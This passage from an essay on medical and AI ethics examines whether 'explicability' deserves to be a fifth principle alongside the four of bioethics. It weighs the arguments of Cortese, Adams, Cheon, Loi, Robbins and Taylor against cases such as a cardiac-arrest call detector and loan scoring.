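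Justice supports two further claims. A patient can complain of discrimination if other patients get more opportunity to have their doubts cleared up. And if a hospital denies her care that she could reasonably expect, she is entitled to a justification, because the decision may rest on a mistake or unfair grounds.

Ursin, Timmermann and Steger conclude from this that medicine doesn't need a fifth principle. Beauchamp and Childress base their four principles on common morality, the norms they think everyone shares, and a principle made for machine learning would fit badly with that. Each added principle also reduces the weight of the others and makes it harder to see how they interact. Sets proposed in other fields are longer, with ten principles for global health nursing and sixteen, including explicability, for AI in nuclear medicine. Ursin and colleagues would still keep the word "explicability"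 because it reminds doctors that informing a patient takes more than disclosing facts.

Their derivation of the duty to explain is convincing. Their conclusion that explicability adds nothing beyond the other principles is less secure, partly because seven position papers can only show what radiologists have asked for so far. The derivation also deals almost entirely with explaining results to doctors and patients. Floridi's version of explicability includes accountability too, which the associations mostly settle by saying that the radiologist is responsible. That may be sensible for radiology, but it leaves open who should be responsible for a system that no professional supervises.

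It is also unclear whether a proposed principle should be rejected because existing ones cover it. Non-maleficence could be rejected on the same grounds, since one can treat avoiding harm as part of doing good. The Belmont Report, an American commission's 1978 statement on research with human subjects, treats it that way and lists only three principles. Ethicists could do without a principle that others cover, but they may still have reasons to list it separately.

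### Ends and requirements

Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2022), in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, reach the same conclusion for AI in general, and they argue from what a principle is rather than from a survey of documents:

1. A principle is a general norm that states an end worth pursuing and supports more specific standards.
2. People want explainability for the sake of other ends, such as avoiding harm and treating people justly.
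3. So explainability is not a principle.

They call it an *epistemic requirement*, something people need to know in order to fulfil a principle. A doctor, for example, has to ask about allergies before she prescribes penicillin, but she asks to avoid harming the patient, and nobody thinks asking is a basic aim of medicine.

On this view, AI needs to be explicable only where another principle requires it. Cortese and colleagues mention an opaque system that controls traffic lights. It might do a lot of good without harming anyone, treating anyone unjustly or interfering with anyone's choices, and they doubt its opacity would then be an ethical reason to reject it. They add that such cases are hard to identify. A program that moves urgent X-rays to the front of the queue makes other patients wait longer and might delay one group of them unfairly, even though it looks harmless.

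Cortese and colleagues also argue that when beneficence seems to conflict with explicability, it really conflicts with one of the other three principles, the one that makes the explanation necessary. Suppose a hospital has to choose between an accurate opaque system and a less accurate readable one. The apparent conflict looks like good evidence that explicability is a fifth principle, because only something with moral weight of its own could conflict with beneficence. Their reply fits the pneumonia project well, since non-maleficence was reason enough to give up the network.

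Cortese and colleagues claim too much when they say that even the most basic form of justice, Aristotle's rule of treating equals equally, requires explainability. They argue that without it nobody can tell whether an algorithm follows the rule, but a counterfactual test can show whether race changes the result. If such a test counts as an explanation, they are right, but then justice requires much less than a mechanistic explanation.

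Their definition of a principle is open to a more serious objection, because people disagree about which ends are final. A utilitarian, who thinks that only well-being matters in itself, may value autonomy only as a means, because people usually know best what will make them happy. By this definition, autonomy isn't a principle for her either. But she can still accept respect for autonomy as a working principle in a hospital, and principlism is useful largely because people with different moral theories can accept the same principles. Cortese and colleagues write only that the four principles seem *more* like final ends than explainability does. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how final an end has to be to count as a principle.

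### A principle about the other principles

Adams takes up this point about the purpose of principlism and rejects the critics' assumption that a principle has to be among the most general moral norms. Beauchamp gives the critics some support, since he wrote in 1995 that he and Childress use "principle" for "the most general normative standards of conduct". Adams replies that Beauchamp and Childress had changed their position by then.

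Adams relies on the bioethicist Søren Holm's reading of Beauchamp and Childress. In the early editions of their textbook, they presented their four principles as *mid-level principles*, between moral theories and decisions about particular patients. People who could never agree on a theory could each accept the principles as more or less right, and the principles drew their authority from that agreement. By the fourth edition, according to Holm, Beauchamp and Childress were deriving them from common morality instead. Adams wants to show only that, within this tradition, a norm can be a principle without being obvious at the most general level. He doesn't insist that the early version was better.

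He also cites a precedent from DeMarco (2005), *Principlism and moral dilemmas*, which proposed adding a "mutuality principle" to the four to deal with conflicts between them. It requires people to "establish the mutual enhancement of all basic moral values". Suppose a patient needs urgent surgery and no one at the hospital speaks her language, so the surgeons must either operate without proper consent or wait while she gets worse. If such cases are likely, the hospital should have arranged for interpreters beforehand, so that it could respect her autonomy and treat her in time. Choosing the lesser wrong and then regretting it or compensating her isn't enough. DeMarco argues that this principle is about the other four and therefore can't be derived from them.

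Adams thinks explicability plays a similar role. It is about the other four principles because it sets out what people have to know, and who has to be answerable, before anyone can apply them to an AI system. It is more specific than a moral theory and more general than a hospital's rules. He also expects every plausible moral theory to endorse it. Professionals can't be responsible for the harm a tool does unless they can understand it, and it would be "reckless" to use tools they know they can't understand. On his account, explicability ranks below the principles it serves, but he sees no difficulty in a ranking, since the British ethicist Raanan Gillon already puts autonomy first among the four.

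### Is it more than a good rule?

Adams's criteria let in too many norms. The rule that hospitals must keep accurate patient records meets them, yet nobody lists record-keeping as a principle of bioethics. Every plausible moral theory would endorse the rule, and it is more specific than a theory but more general than instructions for filling in a form. Without records, doctors couldn't avoid giving a drug that had made the patient ill before, respect a refusal she had put in writing, or show that they treated patients equally.

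Adams could accept record-keeping as a principle, but then the list would soon be very long, and Floridi and Cowls proposed five principles because they thought there were already too many. He could also say that record-keeping is too specific to be a principle. But explicability is more specific, since it applies to only one kind of technology, while hospitals keep records of most of what they do.

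The comparison with mutuality only partly works. A norm about a principle can still follow from that principle. For example, "Check whether your treatments harm people" is about non-maleficence and follows from it, because nobody can reliably avoid harm without checking. Explicability is more like this rule than like mutuality, which has a better claim to independence because none of the four principles covers what to do about conflicts among them. DeMarco's proposal of mutuality also doesn't show that principlists should accept such a principle.

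That leaves the claim about recklessness, which would give explicability some force of its own. Being reckless means knowingly taking a risk without a good enough reason. Doctors who prescribed lithium knew they couldn't explain how it worked, but they weren't reckless if trials had shown it helped. So if understanding a tool means having a mechanistic explanation of it, Adams's claim is false.

It is much more plausible if understanding means knowing what the tool is for, how well people have tested it, and where it is likely to fail. By that standard, the Pittsburgh group would have been reckless to use its network for admissions. But this would have been wrong because of the danger to patients, and non-maleficence already forbids endangering patients without good reason. Adams doesn't argue that using a tool one doesn't understand is wrong even when the risks are well under control, which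 he would need to show to establish a separate principle.

His account also does not support a demand for mechanistic explanations. An enabling principle can require only what people need to fulfil the other principles. If tests let a hospital avoid harm, and a plain account of the system's limits lets a patient decide, describing the internal steps would enable nothing more. The reductionists reach the same conclusion, since an epistemic requirement covers only the knowledge needed to satisfy some principle. The two sides therefore disagree less about mechanism than they seem to.

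### A duty that other duties can outweigh

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes treating explicability as a *prima facie* duty, which is a duty that binds unless another duty outweighs it. The idea comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, whose seven prima facie duties, listed in the book chapter *Health Care Ethics*, include keeping promises and making up for past wrongs. A doctor who has promised to phone a patient at noon may break that promise if she has to deal with an emergency. But the promise still matters, so she should phone later and apologise.

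In Cheon's version, people have a duty to make a machine-learning system explicable when they use it in a morally significant situation, such as a job interview or a court's sentencing decision. The duty falls first on developers, because only they can directly make a system explicable, but the managers who order the system and the regulators who supervise it share the duty. Other considerations can outweigh it. A more accurate diagnosis may matter more, and in an emergency there may be no time for explanations. A full explanation might reveal private information about job applicants. Fairness can also count against explicability, since a simple, readable model may rely on variables that stand in for race or gender. Cheon adds that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it.

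The duty has two purposes. One is the autonomy of the people who make decisions with the system's help. If software tells a doctor only that a patient has skin cancer, she has little to go on in deciding whether to accept the result. The other is the *warranted* trust of the people the decisions affect. A company can increase trust with a friendly chatbot without giving anyone a reason to trust the system. Following the philosopher Karen Jones, Cheon says that someone is trustworthy if she is competent and treats others' reliance on her as a reason to do what they expect. Software can't treat reliance as a reason, so people have to be able to trust the whole arrangement of designers, operators and institutions around it.

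Cheon thinks a pill needs no explanation once people have shown that it is safe and effective and know when to take it. Cheon thinks systems that judge people are different. A job applicant expects such a system to be fair to her as well as usually right, and Cheon argues that nobody can ensure fairness without an explanation. Like the claim about Aristotle's rule, this claim is true only if the results of outside tests can count as explanations.

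Calling the duty prima facie clarifies how strong it is, but not where it comes from. For example, a medical emergency can outweigh a driver's duty to keep to the speed limit, and that duty still exists for the sake of safety. Cheon accepts that explicability is instrumental to more fundamental values, which is most of what the reductionists claim. One of those values, autonomy, is already among the four older principles. Warranted trust isn't, but much of what makes an arrangement trustworthy on this account, such as competence and fairness, seems to fall under them.

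### One principle or three?

Loi, Heitz and Christen (2020), in *A comparative assessment and synthesis of twenty ethics codes on AI*, add control, transparency and accountability to the four principles of bioethics. They base the resulting seven principles on an analysis of twenty of the more than 80 codes then in existence. They call the three additions procedural because each corresponds to a type of action that the codes recommend to organisations: controlling and documenting what they do, informing people, and assigning responsibility.

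A reductionist could reply that these procedures are also means, since they help to protect other values. But it is useful to separate informing people from assigning responsibility. When a single principle covers both, people can easily assume that nobody can be held responsible for a system that nobody can explain.

Accountability also has a better claim than intelligibility to be independent of the four bioethical principles. Suppose a credit agency scores everyone in a city, and the scores happen to be accurate and fair, but nobody at the agency has to answer for them. Many people would think this is already wrong, because the agency has power over residents who can't hold anyone there to account. A reductionist can call this unjust, but justice as a bioethical principle is mainly about sharing benefits and burdens fairly, and it is not obvious that it covers who must answer to whom.

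If autonomy and justice can expand to cover every new duty, the claim that four principles are enough can never be wrong, but it also isn't very informative. Defenders of the flexible reading faced a similar objection when they let almost any disclosure count as an explanation.

Even people who work together count the principles differently. The Swiss Alliance for Data-Intensive Services' *Code of Ethics for Data-Based Value Creation* (2020), whose editors include Loi and colleagues, has six values rather than seven principles. The document explaining the code says that existing guidelines don't agree on how many fundamental values there are. It also says that one firm can be accountable for a data-driven service only if all the companies involved are, so each has to give the others the information they need. Such a rule would help someone in CK's position, since one company calculated her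 score and another refused her the phone contract.

### Twelve tumours

A case where an unexplained system harms nobody and serves all four other principles should show whether explicability has any weight of its own. In an invented example, a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, and a radiologist reads each one. An opaque network then picks out 300 for a second radiologist, who finds tumours in 12 of them that the first reader missed. Giving all 10,000 a second reading would take about 33 times as much extra work. The hospital pays for the additional hours, so nobody waits longer, and tests show that the network helps every group of patients equally well. Patients agree beforehand to its use, knowing that nobody can explain its choices, and a named doctor is in charge of it.

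One of the other 288 patients sees in her records that software picked her scan, and she asks why. She is curious rather than worried, because both radiologists found nothing wrong, but no one can tell her why the software picked it.

Cortese and colleagues would say the hospital owes her nothing more, because none of the four principles requires the explanation. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger would take her wish more seriously, since they think autonomy includes an interest in knowing how one was assessed, whatever the outcome. The hospital can tell her how the two radiologists assessed her, and that may be enough. If it isn't, the hospital has failed to respect her autonomy, so the case doesn't satisfy all four principles. Either way, they don't need a fifth principle. The French radiologists' rule would probably forbid the network, and 12 people would leave the hospital with undetected tumours.

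Adams could answer that explicability exists to enable the other principles and that nothing more is required of it here. He would then agree with Cortese and colleagues about what the hospital should do, and disagree only about the word "principle". Or he could say that the hospital acts wrongly by using a tool it doesn't understand, but then he would have to explain what is wrong with finding 12 tumours without making any patient worse off. For Cheon, the network is probably like the pill, because people have tested it and the radiologists remain free to judge each scan. The hospital also seems to satisfy Loi and colleagues' procedural principles. It wouldn't if it had put nobody in charge, even though every patient would be just as well off.

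Suppose instead that a company offers the hospital a readable model that would pick exactly the same 300 scans but cost £20,000 a year more. If the 12 tumours merely outweighed a duty to explain, only the extra cost now counts against that duty, and the hospital has some reason to pay it. If there never was a duty, the hospital can spend the £20,000 on something else. It is hard to believe that it should buy the model to satisfy one patient's curiosity when the same money would pay for more second readings. On intelligibility, at least, the reductionists seem to be right.

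The example assumes that the network harms nobody, which no real hospital knows. Before anyone found the asthma rule, nobody in Pittsburgh could have identified a patient whom the network would endanger. If people who want an explanation must first show which principle is at risk, a doctor who asked for one at that stage could have offered only a general worry. Making explanation the default requires the developers to look for one, or show why they needn't, before anyone has found a problem.

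A careful reductionist can accept that default, since Cortese and colleagues themselves say it is hard to judge the risk of harm or injustice without some explanation. But a busy manager with a list of four principles might not think to ask for one. That is a good practical reason to list explicability too, though it would be an equally good reason to list accurate record-keeping if hospitals tended to forget it.

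## Do the critics show that there is no such principle under any name?

The reductionists would drop explicability from the list of principles, but they still expect doctors and companies to explain many of their AI systems. Other critics think it is a mistake to demand that AI be explicable at all. The best known, the philosopher Scott Robbins, argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) against every version of the demand he can find, including demands for explainability, transparency or understandability.

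People often run together three claims that critics of this kind might make:

- No valid principle of this kind exists, under any name.
- There is a valid demand for explanations, but the codes aim it at the wrong object.
- Explanations of AI are useful, but nobody is required to provide them.

Robbins mainly holds that the demand for explanations should apply to certain decisions rather than to AI. He thinks that refusing a loan or sentencing a prisoner requires an explanation whoever or whatever decides, and that anyone who can't give one is doing wrong. He grants that explicable AI can be useful. If a program forecast the weather very accurately, people could learn about the weather by finding out which considerations it used, but it wouldn't be wrong to use the forecasts without knowing them.

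London, Durán and Jongsma, and Krishnan all hold that explanations can be useful without being required. The first three would trust medical AI on evidence that it is reliable. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) reviews the arguments of all four. Taylor thinks there are good moral reasons for giving people explanations but doubts that these reasons establish a right to them. None of these critics defends the claim that there is no valid principle, although one of Robbins's arguments would come close to proving it if it worked.

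### Explaining how and explaining why

Robbins argues that the purpose of explicability is control, meaning that someone can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decisions. The explanation should therefore go to the person who uses the algorithm. An applicant refused a loan may be interested to hear that her debts were high for her income, but only someone who knows about lending can judge whether they were high enough to justify the refusal.

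That user needs to know *why* the algorithm reached its result, and Robbins thinks an account of *how* it did so is no help. When his daughter hits her brother, he wants to hear that her brother took her favourite stuffed animal, not that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high velocity. Google's image software once labelled two young Black people as gorillas, and Robbins doubts that a high correlation between the picture and training images of gorillas would have satisfied anyone as an explanation. People wanted to know which features of the picture had led to the label.

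A correct result isn't enough either. Someone who picks a chess move because it makes the board look balanced may have found the best move, but that is no reason to follow her advice on the next one.

This partly supports the flexible reading, since a judge reading a risk score doesn't need a list of the multiplications behind it. But "how" and "why" are closer than the example of the children suggests. The stuffed animal explains the blow only if losing it caused the girl to hit her brother. The claim that a prisoner's race contributed to his risk score is also about causes, and somebody has to test it. Robbins is therefore asking for more than justifying reasons, which may have played no part in the decision, but less than a full mechanistic explanation.

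### Hitting and dancing

Robbins doesn't mind when his daughter suddenly starts to dance and can't say why, because nobody is hurt. It would be a mistake to demand that children be "explicable" in general, and he thinks demanding it of AI is the same mistake. The requirement for an explanation applies to acts and decisions that can cause harm, not to the person or system that makes them.

Many codes seem to allow for this. Floridi and colleagues ask for explanations of socially significant decisions, and the GDPR covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Robbins sees such limits as a concession. He argues that anyone who applies the limit must specify which decisions are significant enough, and then has a list of decisions that need explaining whether a person or a program makes them. He concludes that the principle no longer has anything to do with AI.

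A principle can hold even if its scope is limited, as informed consent does. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate on her, but the hospital doesn't need it to change the curtains in her room. The surgeon may also operate without consent if the patient is unconscious and would otherwise die. Nobody infers from this that informed consent isn't a real requirement.

Robbins could accept this and still object to what the limit leaves, which is a general norm about decisions. But a general norm can need a special version in a field where it is unusually hard to satisfy. Informed consent, for example, rests on the general norm that people usually need permission before they do things to other people's bodies, which applies to tattooists as well as surgeons. Medicine still needs its own version because patients know much less than their doctors, so a doctor has to tell them what they are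 agreeing to before a "yes" means much.

AI makes the general norm about explaining decisions harder to satisfy. If a loan officer refuses an application, the bank can ask her for her reasons afterwards. If an opaque network refuses it, there may be nobody to ask, so the bank has to deal with the problem before it starts to use the network:

1. The bank has to be able to explain its refusals.
2. If a network makes the refusals, the bank can explain them only if it can explain the network's outputs.
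3. So the bank may let a network make the refusals only if it can explain those outputs.

Robbins goes further and tells organisations not to use machine learning for decisions that require an explanation, and to use human-written rules instead. This is itself a rule about AI, and it is stricter than most versions of the principle he rejects.

We also apply the requirement to decision-makers who hold an office. No government should appoint a judge who can never give reasons, even if her first few cases are trivial. A bank's scoring system is more like the judge than like the dancing child, because the bank uses it for one kind of decision, which needs explaining.

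Robbins is right that the need for an explanation comes from what a decision can do to people. A code that requires explicability of every AI system, including one that plays board games, is too broad. But his argument only corrects the scope and grounds of the principle. Organisations are still obliged to explain significant decisions, and this restricts which systems they may use for those decisions.

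### The cardiac-arrest detector

Robbins also argues that a principle of explicability would deprive people of useful systems that carry little risk. AlphaGo, a Google program, beat the world champion at the board game Go without explaining its moves, and nobody needed an explanation. Banks use machine learning to flag suspicious card payments. A false alarm is annoying, but the customer can confirm that she made the payment, and the important question is whether the system works better than the alternatives.

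His most serious example is software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator if it detects signs of cardiac arrest, when the caller has to start chest compressions within minutes. Relying on a 2018 press report, Robbins writes that the software was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. He claims that it can't cause harm, because at worst it misses an arrest and the operator is no worse off than without it. He thinks a principle of explicability would forbid it.

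A randomised trial of such a detector was already under way at the emergency service in Copenhagen. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Between September 2018 and December 2019 the detector processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 of them as suspected arrests. The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of these to two groups, and the alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen in only one group. They then used a national registry to exclude patients who had not had an arrest. They also excluded some other calls, such as those where someone had already started chest compressions.

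That left 654 calls. Dispatchers recognised the arrest in 296 of 318 calls with a visible alert (93.1%) and in 304 of 336 without one (90.5%). The difference was not statistically significant, and dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. The alerts may still have helped. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, and a simple calculation from their counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about two points worse with alerts to about seven points better.

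The detector by itself did find more arrests than the dispatchers. Among all the calls it processed, there were 1,110 confirmed arrests that ambulance staff had not witnessed. It detected 85.0% of these, and the dispatchers 77.5%. But it also raised many more false alarms:

| | Detector | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Share of other calls correctly left alone | 97.4% | 99.6% |
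| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Robbins says that a detector like this should be judged on its accuracy and not on its reasons, but "accuracy" is ambiguous here. The detector finds a larger share of the arrests, while the dispatchers classify a larger share of all calls correctly, roughly 99.5% to 97.3%. This is because arrests are so rare that the detector's extra false alarms outnumber the extra arrests it finds. To choose between these measures, a hospital has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more patient.

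False alarms also cast doubt on the claim that the detector can't cause harm. If dispatchers had followed every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have increased such journeys by only 2.7%, but an ambulance on its way to a false alarm isn't available to anyone else.

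Robbins mentions another possible harm in a footnote, crediting the philosopher Seumas Miller. Operators may start to assume that there is no arrest unless the software reports one, and miss arrests they would otherwise have noticed. The Copenhagen trial couldn't test this, because the researchers randomised only calls in which the software had raised an alert. Over-reliance would cause harm when the software raised no alert for an arrest, as happened with about 15% of the confirmed arrests, or some 170 patients.

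In the trial, dispatchers seem to have relied on the detector too little. In 22 calls, the dispatcher never recognised a real cardiac arrest despite an alert on the screen. *To explain or not to explain?*, which two of the trial's researchers co-wrote, suggests that a lack of trust may be one cause. A dispatcher who doubted an alert could only follow it or ignore it. If the software had highlighted the words that triggered it, she could have judged whether they mattered or asked the caller about them. But *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that no study has investigated why dispatchers disregarded the alerts. More than four in five alerts were false, which might have been reason enough to disregard them.

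Evidence is still scarce. A systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, includes only three studies on recognising arrests and getting help to patients.

Robbins's central point still holds after the trial. A dispatcher can check an alert by asking the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, so it would be unreasonable to ban the detector merely because nobody can explain it. But the principle doesn't ban it, because the European expert group that adopted explicability accepts other measures where explanations are missing. According to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, an independent team assessed the detector against that group's guidelines while Copenhagen was already using it. The team identified the lack of explanations as an ethical issue, which is much weaker than a prohibition.

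### The catch-22

Robbins's remaining argument is the most radical, because it would make explicability pointless where people most want it. He names it after Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*, in which an airman can leave combat only if he is insane and asks to stop, but asking shows that he is sane.

Suppose that a bank spends millions on a network that explains its decisions. It refuses one applicant because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. It accepts another because he has little debt relative to his savings and a high income relative to his rent. A loan officer should overrule the refusal and let the acceptance stand. But she can do this only because she already knows which considerations are acceptable, and Robbins thinks the bank could then have put those considerations into an ordinary program. His argument can be set out like this:

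1. An explanation gives someone control over a decision only if she can tell whether the considerations it cites are acceptable.
2. If she can tell that, she knows which considerations are acceptable for such decisions.
3. If she knows that, people can write the considerations down as rules.
4. If they can write the rules, they don't need machine learning.
5. So wherever explanations give people control, machine learning is redundant.

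The problem is the step from judging considerations to writing rules. Buijsman replies that people are often good at judging decisions they couldn't reduce to exact steps. They can tell whether someone has correctly identified a cat, and on the right basis, but nobody has defined what makes something look like a cat. They can tell a good driver from a bad one without being able to describe fully how to drive. Researchers turned to machine learning because such rules are hard to write.

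The argument also fails for loans, where the considerations are easy to name. Suppose everyone agrees that a lender should look only at income and debt:

$$\text{score} = a \times \text{income} - b \times \text{debt}$$

The agreement doesn't determine the weights $a$ and $b$. Take an applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 25 (in thousands of pounds), and a lender that approves scores of 40 or more. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ she scores 25 and the lender refuses her. With $a = 2.5$ and $b = 3$ she scores 50 and gets the loan. Both rules use only acceptable considerations. To find out which predicts repayment better, the lender needs data on past borrowers and a method of learning from that data.

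The pneumonia project is a counterexample, because machine learning and explanations were useful together in it. The doctors could say what was wrong with the asthma rule, but that didn't mean anyone could have written down how much each of 46 variables, in every combination, changes a patient's risk of dying. The readable model of 2015 had to learn those amounts from data before doctors could correct them.

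Robbins notes that he is discussing deep learning, so he might set such readable models aside. He would then have a good argument for using a readable model where it performs as well as deep learning, which is close to the default that Babic and Cohen propose. But it wouldn't follow that explanations make machine learning redundant.

Robbins also considers explanations that cite a factor nobody has considered. If a diagnostic system relied on a patient having a very specific eye colour, a doctor couldn't immediately tell whether that was an acceptable reason. Researchers could test it, and if eye colour did indicate the disease, programmers could add it to an ordinary rule. Robbins concludes that such an explanation adds to knowledge but can't justify the diagnosis. It can't when the doctor first reads it, but it does tell her that the diagnosis rests on something untested, which is a good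 reason to order another test before treating the patient. By Robbins's own definition, disregarding or challenging a result is a form of control.

Robbins (2025) undermines his own catch-22 in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*. He writes that people use machine learning to detect patterns they can't put into words or code. His example is handwritten numbers, which people read easily even though they can't articulate the patterns a program would need. If so, people can judge an answer without being able to write the rule. This later paper relies instead on the argument that nobody can tell whether an explanation of such a pattern is true.

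### Checking the answer instead

Robbins now begins with whether anyone can check an output without an explanation. If he asks his daughter whether she has cleaned her room, he can go and look. If she tells him that school was great, he can't verify it, so he might ask her what made it great. He sorts the outputs of AI systems in the same way:

| Output | Robbins's example | How people can check it | What an explanation could add, in his view |
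|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable by other means | A mole is cancerous | A biopsy | Ideas for medical research |
| A move in a game | A surprising chess or Go move | Whether it helps to win | Lessons for players |
| An "ideal" | The best candidate for a job | No independent check, since someone better may have missed out | Nothing reliable enough to be of ethical use |
| Generated text or images | Documentation for software | Whether it serves its purpose, with factual claims checked separately | Nothing that the user needs |

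He concludes that explanations of opaque systems can teach people something but have no ethical value. When someone can verify an output, that check already gives them control. When nobody can, an explanation would be valuable if people could trust it, but he thinks they can't. He considers only methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain individual outputs after the fact, and not models that people can read directly.

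In his claim about verification, he overlooks the difference between an answer that someone could check and one that someone will check in time. A doctor takes a biopsy when the system labels a mole as cancerous. Suppose that 20 moles in 1,000 are cancerous and the system finds 18 of them. Biopsies confirm those 18, but two patients go home with cancer because the system labeled their moles harmless and nobody checked. The pneumonia network's low-risk labels were verifiable too, but verifying one meant sending an asthmatic home and seeing whether she died. In such cases, an accurate explanation can help someone decide which answers to check.

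Robbins has a good argument for doubting the accuracy of an explanation that translates a network's patterns into human terms. People can't read the patterns themselves, so they can't check the explanation, just as someone who knows no German can't check a translation from German. He compares using such explanations in hiring to asking an outside committee to guess what the hiring committee considered, without speaking to it. He also cites an experiment by Moreira Cunha and Diniz Junqueira Barbosa in which SHAP explanations confused people with advanced mathematical training and did not improve their performance at classifying cases.

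But people can test a translation without knowing the language. If a note supposedly means "turn left at the church", a traveller can show it to a German driver and see where he goes. Researchers test explanations of networks similarly, by changing the parts that supposedly matter and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Anthropic researchers, for example, swapped the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for "California" ones. Such tests support individual claims but leave most of the network unexplained, so Robbins is right that people shouldn't treat these explanations as complete.

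He is also right that an explanation can't guarantee that a system ignores race. A hiring system with no input for race may still rely on a combination of address, name and other details that nobody recognises as a proxy for race. But explanations can still have ethical value. If an accurate one reveals that a system penalised an applicant for her address, that is worth knowing even if the explanation missed other faults. Robbins himself says that a judge should reject a risk score if she learns that it depended on the prisoner's race.

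His practical advice is to avoid opaque models altogether where interpretability is a requirement, which presupposes that it sometimes is. For important decisions that nobody can verify, such as whom to hire, his position comes close to a strict reading of the principle, because the alternative he leaves is a system that people can read. The user remains responsible for the outputs and their consequences, and has to check them or do without the system.

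### Taylor's case for judging outcomes

Taylor argues that there may be good moral reasons to give people access to explanations, such as helping them see whether a decision was fair or how to get a better one, but that people have a *right* to explanations only if those reasons are strong enough to justify the burden of providing them. Supporters of explanations tend to merge these two claims.

Taylor asks which explanations would serve these purposes, to find out what people would have a right to. The explanations have to identify difference makers, factors without which the decision would have gone the other way, at a level of detail that suits the person asking. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. That explanation may be enough if she wants to know what to change. If she wants to know whether the refusal was fair, she also has to ask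 why loan history counts. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might count only because it correlates with being rich. At that level she needs a reason, and Taylor raises three difficulties about providing one.

One difficulty is that difference makers may not be available for complex systems. Taylor calls this an open empirical question, but she seems too pessimistic about individual decisions, because counterfactual explanations identify some difference makers even for neural networks, though they may miss others.

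She also doubts that it makes sense to ask a machine for its reasons. People ask one another for reasons to understand and hold accountable a being like themselves, and Taylor thinks asking this of a program is like asking a cloud why it rained. This is plausible for the program, but the applicant can ask the bank. People there had reasons for choosing to collect loan histories and let a system use them. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect the reasons of the company that uses it, but points out that companies usually keep those reasons hidden. That secrecy is a policy that a law can change, as the Court of Justice's judgment in CK's case shows.

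The remaining difficulty is that, to meet the demand, banks, hospitals and social media companies would have to accept far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced. Taylor thinks the case for the right therefore has to be very strong, but doesn't think this burden refutes it. Limiting the right to decisions with serious effects, as European law does, lightens the burden considerably.

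Even if all three difficulties were decisive, they would count only against an individual right. A hospital could still have good reason to prefer systems it can explain, and that is enough to support a principle that other considerations can outweigh.

Taylor instead recommends judging automated systems by what they do to people. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which starts from what women face rather than what men feel about them. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, even if nobody intended it or can say how it happens.

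This works well for patterns across many decisions and still allows a good deal of accountability. A regulator can compare a bank's refusal rates and hold the bank responsible for them without asking for anyone's reasons. It does much less for a single person. Suppose the bank decides 10,000 applications with fair and accurate results overall, but refuses one woman because it has mixed up her file with someone else's. Statistics about outcomes will not show her the mistake. She has to know which data the bank used. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records of outcomes are incomplete.

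Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve the purposes people want explanations for, and leaves that for a more developed proposal to show. Krishnan makes a similar case, arguing that people can deal with discrimination largely by examining results and training data. She adds that when a system and a human expert disagree, it helps to know which indicators each relied on. Buijsman answers that the system and the expert may rely on the same indicators and still disagree, as two doctors can over the same blood pressure, and that the way to settle this is to ask for reasons. He concludes only that input features and outcome measures probably can't do everything that reasons do, not that explanations are required.

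### Explainability, transparency, understandability

Robbins treats "explicability", "transparency" and "explainability" as names for one demand because many codes use them that way. Their meanings are unsettled. In the European guidelines, explicability is the principle, transparency is a way of realising it, and explainability is only one means to transparency. An argument against explainability may therefore not apply to the other two.

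Robbins attacks *explainability* in the sense that someone can state the considerations behind a particular output. His arguments show that requiring this of every system would be too broad, and that people shouldn't trust an explanation just because a program produced it. But they don't show that a bank may refuse loans without explaining why, and Robbins himself denies that it may.

*Transparency* can mean the same thing, as when a code requires transparency about the reasons for a decision. It can also mean openness about where the training data came from and how developers built and tested the system. Robbins exempts this second kind, saying that one can support it without supporting explicability. His arguments would be weak against it anyway. The catch-22 doesn't arise, because nobody has to judge whether a record of the training data is an acceptable reason for a diagnosis. The complaint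 that codes aim at the decision-maker also fails, because the training data belong to the system as a whole and not to any one decision. The point about low risk still applies, since few people need a record of the training data for a Go program.

*Understandability* adds that the information has to make sense to its audience. The critics' arguments apply to understanding one output just as they do to explainability, but they mostly don't apply to understanding the system in general. Robbins mentions software that classifies moles well on average but poorly on dark skin. He says this has nothing to do with explicability, because the software doesn't take skin colour into account and is simply bad at the task for some patients. But a doctor who knows about the weakness understands the tool better than one who doesn't. In 2019 Robbins declined to call such information explicability, but he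 granted that it could significantly help society decide whether to use an algorithm.

| Name, and what it asks for | Wrong object? | Too strict for low-risk uses? | Catch-22? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability: the considerations behind one output | Corrects the grounds, but the demand survives for significant decisions | Yes, if it covers every system | Applies but fails |
| Transparency about reasons | The same | The same | The same |
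| Transparency about data and testing | No | Only for trivial uses | Doesn't arise |
| Understandability of one output | As for explainability | As for explainability | As for explainability |
| Understandability of the system's purpose and limits | No | Only for trivial uses | Doesn't arise |

None of these names covers accountability, the other half of the principle, and Robbins's own argument depends on it. He wants people to control algorithms because only people can be held morally accountable, and he would forbid using machine learning for a decision if it left people unable to explain what they had done.
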